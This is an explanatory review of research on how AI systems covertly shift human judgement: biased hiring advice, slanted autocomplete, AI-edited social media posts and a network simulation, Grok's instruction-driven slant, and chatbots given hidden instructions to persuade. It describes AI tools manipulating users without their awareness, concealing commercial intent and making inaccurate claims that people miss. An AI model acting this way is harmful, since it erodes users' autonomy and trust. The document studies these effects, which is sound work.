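Participants also had no good reason to reject a suggestion, because nobody can read a stranger's character from a photograph and their answers had no consequences. The study did not include a later round without advice, so it does not show whether the change lasted.

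Hiring is a more realistic test. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between applicants for 16 high- and low-status jobs across 1,526 scenarios. The applicants were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers signalled race through names and affinity group memberships, and controlled résumé quality. They showed some participants recommendations from a simulated AI system, whose degree of racial bias they based on estimates for real systems.

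According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates when they had no advice from AI or when its advice was neutral. When the advice was moderately biased, they tended to favor the candidates the AI preferred. When it was severely biased, they chose those candidates about 90% of the time.

They did this whether the system favoured White or non-White applicants, so the result looks more like deference to the AI than agreement with a stereotype. Participants in Allan's experiments similarly accepted advice in both directions. The bias was also subtle for a reason that has little to do with wording. A single recommendation of a qualified White man looks normal, and the pattern shows only across many decisions.

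Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately spot and correct AI bias, so rules that require a human reviewer are not enough. This matters because, in a survey cited by HCAMag, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. But the experiment was a lenient test of reviewers, because an employer loses nothing by choosing the applicant the AI recommends if the applicants are equally good. A harder test would have the system recommend a clearly weaker applicant and measure how many people objected.

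Reviewers who usually follow a system's recommendations also don't turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose a hypothetical system compares equally good applicants and recommends the SAE writer over the AAE writer 55% of the time. If reviewers follow 90% of its recommendations, regardless of which applicant it favors, the SAE writer will get the job 54% of the time. Human review would hardly reduce the bias, but the total harm would depend mostly on how biased the system was and how many applicants it handled.

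### Missing evidence on real decisions

Few studies have looked at real applicants, but *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates from a working recruitment platform. Recruiters made some lists by searching CVs themselves, an AI system made others by matching candidates to jobs, and the two worked together on the rest. The recruiters' own lists were more gender-fair than the AI's, and lists were fairer when people deliberated more. These results are more encouraging about human judgement than Wilson's experiment, though the recruiters who searched without AI had no biased recommendations to resist. The study also covered only gender, and it did not measure who was hired from the lists.

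The exposure rate is a particular problem for dialect. Most AAE speakers can also write in standard English and are likely to do so in a job application, so the text that reaches a biased screening system might contain no dialect. The bias is more likely to matter where software processes informal language, such as social media posts, messages to a landlord or transcripts of recorded speech. None of the dialect studies measures how often that happens, or whether anyone lost a home or a job as a result.

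The evidence about human prejudice is better. Abdullah and Orji describe a 1999 study in which one man telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly White areas, he got far fewer appointments to view a home when he used AAE or Chicano English than when he used SAE. An equivalent study of AI would send matched messages in two dialects to landlords or employers who use automated screening, and count the replies.

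## Biased autocomplete

Autocomplete can affect the writer before anyone else reads the text. Email programs, word processors and phones now offer to finish people's sentences. If the suggestions consistently favor one side of an argument, people may argue for that side in their writing, and perhaps come to believe it.

The suggestions in this research are overt in their wording, but the writer doesn't know that most of them lean the same way, which makes them a form of stealth persuasion. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person starts an answer about the death penalty with "In my view", and the assistant suggests adding that it should be illegal in America because it breaks the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That suggestion is an explicit argument that presents a contested legal claim as fact.

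### The 2023 experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation when they stopped typing for about a second and a half. They could accept the suggestion one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing.

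The software began each request to GPT-3 with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. It repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise GPT-3's suggestions tended to match the view of any writer who argued firmly for the other side.

The assistant had a large effect on what people wrote. Their sentences had about twice the odds of supporting the assistant's side as sentences by people who wrote alone, and the overall difference in the opinions expressed was about 0.5 SD. The effect on a later survey was smaller. Of those who had the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had no assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD.

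Opinions moved less than half as far as the essays did. Some people probably accepted convenient sentences they only half believed, and people who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted essays. Convenience can't be the whole explanation, though, because the essays of people who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the assistant's side.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating an opinion first might have made them stick to it. These recollections differed between the groups by 0.14 SD, although random assignment should have made the groups' real starting opinions about equal. Some people may have changed their minds and then misremembered their original opinions. This also makes it less certain that people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the assistant, since the assistant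 may have persuaded some of them during the task.

### Testing more topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In one experiment, everyone wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education, and the assistant offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of it. In the other, participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant took a liberal or a conservative side depending on the topic.

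| | Social media (2023) | Standardised testing (2026) | Four topics (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Comparison groups | No assistant | No assistant, or a list of the same arguments | No assistant |
| Warnings about bias | None | None | Before or after writing, for some |
| Earlier opinion | Recalled afterwards | Not measured | Measured weeks before |

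Afterwards, participants gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". Unrelated questions helped hide the survey's purpose. In the experiment on standardised testing, people who had used the slanted assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. In the other experiment, people who had used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those without it didn't. Because the researchers had a record of those earlier opinions, they avoided the main weakness of the 2023 design, which relied on people's memories of what they used to think.

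Half a point is a substantial shift for one short essay. Velez and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot that openly argued its case moved people by 0.49 points, also on a five-point scale, so the writing assistant had about as much influence. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but it gives no sign that hiding the aim made the persuasion weak. But opinions hardly changed when a chatbot only mentioned a policy in passing during ordinary use.

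### Whether people noticed

According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who were given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also said it had not influenced their thinking or arguments. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of the people who disagreed with the slant noticed it, compared with 10% of those who agreed.

The question about balance is poor because it asks two things at once, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided has no good way to answer. People writing an opinion piece may also not expect balance from a tool that is helping them make their case. The denials of influence are better evidence that people were unaware of it, since the group as a whole shifted measurably.

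Shoppers often don't notice slanted advice either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on buying e-books, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored title when a chatbot was free to promote it, but only 17.9% detected any persuasion. When the chatbot also concealed its intent, detection fell to 9.5%.

Only about 14% of participants in the 2023 experiment guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. This makes it less likely that the results came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

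### Believing what one has written

Williams-Ceci and colleagues think that part of the shift comes from people working slanted views into their own writing. Older research in psychology had found that getting people to write in favour of a view can bring them closer to it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, told PsyPost that there are several possible reasons:

- Cognitive dissonance, where people adjust their opinion to match what they have written.
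- Self-perception, where people work out what they think by looking at what they wrote.
- Biased scanning, where arguments for one side come to mind more easily after writing about them.

The main evidence for this explanation comes from the group that read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Reading the list shifted people's views less than autocomplete did, even though the arguments were the same, so new information can't account for the whole effect.

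However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing. People could skim the list before the essay and forget it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they decided what to say next. Autocomplete may just have made people pay more attention to the arguments. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded only that the added information did not fully explain the influence. That fits the evidence better than the later version's claim that part of the influence came from people adopting slanted views in their writing.

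The explanation that people come to believe the sentences they accept from the assistant can't account for those who accepted none. In the standardised testing experiment, roughly 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that this held for people who used none of the suggested text across all the topics.

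People who accept no suggestions are not a random group. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its side than average, which would make their shift look smaller than it was. But some people may have ignored the suggestions because they already agreed and had plenty to say. Comparing people's opinions with those they gave weeks earlier, as in the four-topic experiment, is a good way to tell these possibilities apart.

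The self-persuasion explanation can still hold if the suggestions changed what these people wrote in their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect by interviewing 19 people straight after a similar writing task, while replaying the session on screen, and by analysing the logs of 1,291 participants from the 2023 experiment.

Many interviewees had begun asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggested criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. After a few good suggestions, some began to press the tab key to accept text without reading to the end. They still felt in control because they could always reject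 or edit the text, although they could only choose among the ideas that the assistant offered.

In the logs, people who had seen a suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or bullying, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. For example, if 20% of people who saw no suggestion on a topic wrote about it, 29% of those who saw one would. This fits the idea that people absorb suggestions without accepting them, but doesn't prove it, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had already typed. Someone who began a paragraph on bullying would tend to get suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

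People can also write about a suggested topic without agreeing with the suggestion. Two interviewees argued against suggestions they disliked. If this were common among people who accepted no suggestions, their opinions should have moved away from the assistant's side.

The logs also support the simpler explanation that autocomplete holds people's attention. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average session of about 250 seconds. Bhat and colleagues used the pauses of people without an assistant to estimate that those people would have seen suggestions for only 72 seconds. People with the assistant therefore seem to have spent at least 37 extra seconds considering its suggestions. On average they took nearly a third of their text from it, but spent only about 7.5% less time writing.

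Biased scanning is the easiest of Williams-Ceci's three possible explanations to reconcile with the people who accepted no suggestions, because reading a suggestion could be enough to bring one side's arguments to mind. Dissonance and self-perception both require people to have written something slanted. An experiment could show all participants the same suggestions at the same moments but disable the tab key for half the participants. If opinions shifted equally in both groups, accepting the text would not matter much. The researchers could then check whether the essays written without the tab key were also slanted.

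Whether this influence counts as manipulation or persuasion depends partly on how it works. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on all three experiments, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations." Yet a writer can read each suggested argument and reject it, which is normally a mark of persuasion. The writer can't examine the selection of arguments, because nothing shows which ones the assistant left out. A more balanced set of suggestions might remove the effect if it depends on that selection, but might help less if people come to believe their own sentences, since they would still be adopting whichever suggestions they accepted.

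### The failure of warnings

In the four-topic experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

The result rules out a large benefit from a warning, but probably not a small one. Suppose the 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups: no assistant, an assistant without a warning, an assistant with a warning before, and an assistant with a warning after. Suppose also that the assistant shifted opinion by 0.36 SD, as the open conversation did in the study by Velez and colleagues. If a warning removed a quarter of this shift, the difference would be only 0.09 SD. A comparison between two groups of about 274 people would miss that difference more often than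 not, even after adjusting for people's earlier opinions.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did find a reduction of about this size, but in open conversations. 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a general notice that AI systems can be biased, which made no difference to the persuasive effect. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, which cut the effect by 23%. When the message also described the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive and included a photograph of him beside a politician from that party, the effect fell by 28%.

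The type of warning therefore seems to matter. Science News compares a warning used in the autocomplete research to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is closer to the general notice that failed here. But people also responded to the partisan warnings by writing more and arguing back, which is easy in a debate with a chatbot and less natural for someone trying to finish an essay. The partisan warnings also left more people with false beliefs, because ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was correcting mistakes.

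Labels that only identify a text or chatbot as AI do even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one, even though nearly everyone remembered the label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence, which suggests that they need to know its aim, not just that it is AI.

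Even a detailed warning may change what people think of an AI system without changing its effect on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this pattern for chatbots that flatter users. The paper suggests that warnings affect people's considered judgement of the system, while the system may influence them through feelings such as being understood. Warnings could also leave the influence of biased autocomplete unchanged if it works by bringing certain arguments to mind, because knowing that a suggestion is slanted doesn't make a person forget it.

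Changing the interface may therefore be more promising. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared beside the slanted suggestions as people wrote. Bhat and colleagues propose moving suggestions that might change the direction of an essay to a sidebar, or offering several alternatives at once. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. The interviews make these ideas plausible, but whether they reduce the shift in opinion still needs testing.

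### From one essay to everyday writing

The experiments show how a deliberately slanted tool can affect people who have to write about the topic it is slanted on. In 2023, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Bhat and colleagues report that the companies behind most commercial autocomplete tools say their tools avoid openly political content. The slant in those tools is therefore likely to be much weaker.

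A tool can still influence writing without anyone intending it to. In an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), which Bhat and colleagues cite, AI suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style. The study had only 118 participants from India and the United States, and a change in writing style doesn't show that opinions changed. Researchers have also looked for unrequested slant in AI edits of social media posts, but the experiments on autocomplete and opinion didn't test for unrequested slant.

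All the participants were also volunteers in paid online studies, with no stake in their essays and no real readers. Someone writing to an employer or a friend might reject more suggestions, but they might also feel more committed to what they wrote after sending it, which could make the effect stronger.

Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, because each experiment measured opinions soon after a single writing session. Jakesch and colleagues thought it was probably temporary, and afterward sent participants an explanation of the experiment with a link to arguments on both sides. Because the later debriefing failed, there is reason to doubt that an explanation alone would undo the effect.

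The closest evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, also about social media. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either slanted in favour of it or balanced. The slanted version shifted opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. A shift from autocomplete might fade at a similar rate, but these people were having a conversation rather than writing an essay.

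No independent team seems to have directly replicated these experiments, and four of the six researchers behind the 2026 paper had also worked on the 2023 experiment. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites other work in which AI suggestions influenced writers' opinions, especially when the suggestions were a paragraph long. If length matters that much, phone keyboards that suggest one word at a time may have far less influence than the assistants in these experiments.

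Naaman points out that a small shift could still matter in politics, since 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who thought social media was good for society by ten percentage points. If a slanted assistant changed votes by as much, about 200,000 Pennsylvanians would have to write about the election with its help for it to win over 20,000 voters, and the effect would have to last until they voted. A widely used email program might have that many users in the state, but most of them would be writing about something else.

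## AI-edited social media posts

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers instructed the assistants to favor one side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for a slant that nobody had asked for in language models that polish people's social media posts. They then simulated a network where many users relied on such a tool, and concluded that small slants in individual posts can add up to a much larger shift in collective opinion.

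Nobody has observed such a shift in a real population. The evidence consists of measurements of text and a mathematical model, and no people took part in the research.

### How the posts changed

The researchers asked the models to improve tweets from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They also had the models turn single-sentence arguments into posts, which brought the total to 13 topics, including gun control and the death penalty. They always told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The main analysis used four fairly small open models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba. An appendix added five more, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

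Five programs scored each post's stance by comparing its meaning with the average meaning of human-written posts for and against the topic. Their combined score ran from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and put 87% of the original tweets on the correct side. The slant of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's.

Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the tweets towards support for every topic except atheism. Meta's and Mistral's models behaved similarly, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B showed a clear slant only on feminism. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) add in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that the models' edits tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and oppose the death penalty.

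These averages leave out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, because Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that users wouldn't publish them. The table shows how often such flips happened.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
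| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed far fewer posts on most topics, but its flips were still lopsided on gun control, feminism and the death penalty.

Some flips are misreadings of the post. One tweet mocked alarm about cracking ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and the edited version called for climate action. In other cases, the score may reflect a change in tone rather than opinion. Someone joked about being scared of ending up as a vicar, and a larger Gemma model turned this into a cheerful request for prayers. The score on atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06, although neither version mentioned atheism. Gemma 3 12B also made posts more favourable to both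 Clinton and Trump, which looks more like general positivity than a political leaning.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the measure by telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the slant moved in the expected direction. The score therefore picks up real political differences, but it could still count some cheerfulness as support.

Asking a model for its opinion on a topic wouldn't reliably reveal the slant of its edits. Stated opinions and slant were moderately correlated across topics, but the models tended to edit posts against atheism even though they produced favourable statements about it when asked.

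### Whether people accept the edits

The simulation assumes that users publish what the tool gives them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected their opinions. Participants changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. People might check more carefully before posting under their own names, but the assumption looks reasonable.

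Separate readers, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme out of 100 when the writers had used AI. In a follow-up, a detailed instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced this exaggeration only from 7.4 points to 6.2, which was not statistically significant.

However, AI can make posts sound more extreme without making them lean to one side overall. If it makes supporters of a policy sound keener and opponents sound more hostile, the average opinion expressed may not change. By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. In all these studies, AI changed the opinions people seemed to hold, but the evidence for a consistent slant to one side, which the accumulation argument needs, comes mainly from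 the automatic scores.

### The simulation

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how people in a network influence each other. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and in each round everyone updates theirs by this rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · yⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, so xᵢ(0) is the opinion they started with.
- λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that starting opinion.
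- yⱼ(t) is the opinion in person j's post as others see it. If j uses the AI tool, this is the edited version.
- Wᵢⱼ is how much i is influenced by j. For each person, these weights add up to 1.

People's new opinions are a weighted average of their original opinion and what they read. The original opinion keeps its weight however long the process runs.

The connections between people came from real samples of Twitter, now X (81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links), Facebook (4,039 users) and Google Plus, but the opinions were invented. In the main simulations, 60% of users passed every post through Gemma and the rest never used it. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the model for 100 rounds, with varying levels of stubbornness and support.

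On abortion, the average opinion always ended up further in the direction of Gemma's slant than without AI. The shift was up to 8.9 times the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. An earlier version of the paper gave 9.2, which press reports such as Ara's *How does AI manipulate us* (2026) repeated.

### Where the multiplier comes from

An invented example shows how the nudges add up. Everyone starts with an opinion of 0.45 and uses the tool, and each edit adds 0.02 to the opinion in a post. Stubbornness is 0.3, so people give 30% of the weight to their starting opinion and 70% to what they read.

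1. In the first round everyone reads posts at 0.47 and moves to 0.464, a shift of 0.014.
2. Their next posts start from 0.464 and come out at 0.484. The total shift grows to 0.024.
3. After the third round it is 0.031.

Each round adds less than the one before, and the total levels off at 0.047, or 2.3 times a single nudge. With stubbornness at 0.1, the total would level off at 0.18, or nine times a single nudge. At 0.5 it would equal one nudge, and above that it would be smaller.

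Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a general formula for a simplified case in which everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others:

long-run shift ÷ average single edit = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Here m is the share of the original opinion that survives an edit. The tool moves each post part of the way towards a target opinion, so each edit changes less as people approach that opinion. If each edit covers a tenth of the distance (m = 0.9), the multiplier at a stubbornness of 0.1 drops from 9 to 4.7.

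The result therefore depends most on how stubborn people are assumed to be. In the simplified case, a multiplier of 8.9 is possible only if people give about 90% of the weight to what others post and 10% to what they originally thought. This limit doesn't apply exactly to the simulated edits, which follow more complicated curves. The network data make the simulation look more realistic than it is, because the simplified formula doesn't depend on the network's shape.

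*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks* (2017) reports that experiments have validated the underlying rule for small and medium-size groups, but that doesn't show how much weight people give to posts on a feed of thousands. In a single round, someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 moves 70% of the way from their starting opinion to the average opinion they read. One post rarely has that effect, so a round would have to represent a long period of reading, and the model doesn't specify how long.

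### Grok and a single instruction

A platform can also change a tool's slant through the instructions it gives the model. Users of X can press "Explain this post" to have Grok, xAI's chatbot, add context to someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from the instructions X had published and ran it five times on each of 78 tweets about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok made three points each time, and GPT-5.4 classified all 1,170 points by stance.

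For pro-choice tweets, 35% of Grok's points supported the tweet's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated runs, the estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time and traced the imbalance to the one that asked for objectivity and for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, Grok showed no statistically significant imbalance.

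This is good evidence that the guideline caused most of the imbalance, since the tweets and the model stayed the same. It doesn't show which phrase caused it, and the test covered only one topic and a small set of old tweets. No one measured whether Grok's explanations changed readers' minds.

A few lines of instructions had caused trouble before. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI traced unwanted replies from Grok that July to three lines, one of which told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

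### What would make the total smaller or larger

Grok's slant on abortion was the opposite of Gemma's. If people read posts edited by one tool and explanations written by the other, the two slants would partly cancel out. People also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigners who don't use either tool. The table extends the invented example, with each edit still adding 0.02. In the last row, half the influence on people comes from outside sources whose opinions stay fixed at the original average.

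| Weight on starting opinion | Users with the tool | Outside influence | Long-run shift | Multiple of one nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | None | 0.180 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 100% | None | 0.047 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 100% | None | 0.009 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 60% | None | 0.028 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 60% | Half | 0.006 | 0.3 |

Forgetting would reduce the total too. If half of each change wore off before the next round, the multiplier in the second row would fall from 2.3 to about 0.5. Even without forgetting, the shift in this model fades once people stop using the tool, because everyone moves back toward their starting opinions. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the shift shrinks by 30% each round.

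Partial adoption may help less than the table suggests. When Tsirtsis and colleagues made people with strong opinions less likely to use AI, the average moved further in the direction of the slant, so the effect evidently depends on who uses the tool as well as how many people do.

The simulation also keeps the network fixed, whereas real users follow and unfollow each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI can make people less likely to end up surrounded by people who agree with them. That would expose them to more opposing messages, which might weaken a shared slant.

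Other omissions could make the simulated shift too small. In the model, an edit affects only readers, but writers may also come to believe the edits they accept, as the autocomplete experiments suggest. Edited posts in the model are also no more persuasive than unedited ones. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved people 1.4 points out of 100 further towards the writer's position than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and was not significant where AI had changed that impression little.

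Models from several companies gave similar results, which is concerning because a slant shared by many models would be harder to escape than one confined to a single product. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain the similarity. But the size of the slant isn't fixed, since it differed between Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Harm could therefore accumulate under certain conditions, but nobody has measured those conditions together. Research on pervasive discrimination has a similar gap, and in the one long field experiment on hidden persuasion, the effect did not grow over eight weeks.

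Wide use is the most plausible of these conditions. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. These figures measure fully generated posts rather than the share of users who have AI edit their own drafts, and most LinkedIn posts presumably aren't about abortion or gun control. In July 2026 LinkedIn replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one meant to proofread without changing the writer's voice. Proofreading should leave less room for slant, but it may not remove it, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

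## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion in a field experiment with real users, unlike the simulations of AI-edited posts. For eight weeks in 2026, their chatbot slipped arguments about one economic policy into its everyday help. They compared the effect with that of a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly about the same policy.

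### How far open argument moves people

Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots are persuasive. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a set position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and they rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. People who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted their opinions 11.8 points further than a control group did.

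Talking to GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for reading a 200-word argument by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

- Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies added 2.3 points for open models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.
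- An instruction to give facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.
- Information about the user, such as their age and politics, added about 0.4 points.

The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Fact-heavy arguments aren't always more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models in an experiment with 12,988 people, and it made no difference overall. The instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7 and raised the other models' effects by less than two points each. The models were more persuasive than a real campaign video on immigration, with an effect of 20.3 points compared with 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at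 most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so people also spent more time with the chatbots.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who were good at persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it. (The last row comes from a separate analysis, so it implies a slightly higher total for AI.)

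| Human persuaders | Shift (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well prepared and had an incentive to win. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the 56 spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

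AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is a correlation between group averages, and the limits on AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the claims may not be what persuades people. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly failed to notice when a partner was making things up.

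AI also raised more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

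### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Participants in such experiments discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot could do when people used it for their own purposes. They built a platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, then emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. People who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot.

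For the first four weeks, participants used the new chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. This gave them time to get used to it, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion:** 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income.
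- **Control:** 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- **Open persuasion:** 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because most Americans don't have firm opinions about it, which should make them easier to persuade. It also relates to everyday questions about jobs and money, so a chatbot has more chances to bring it up than, say, gun control. And AI companies might want to promote it as a response to job losses from AI.

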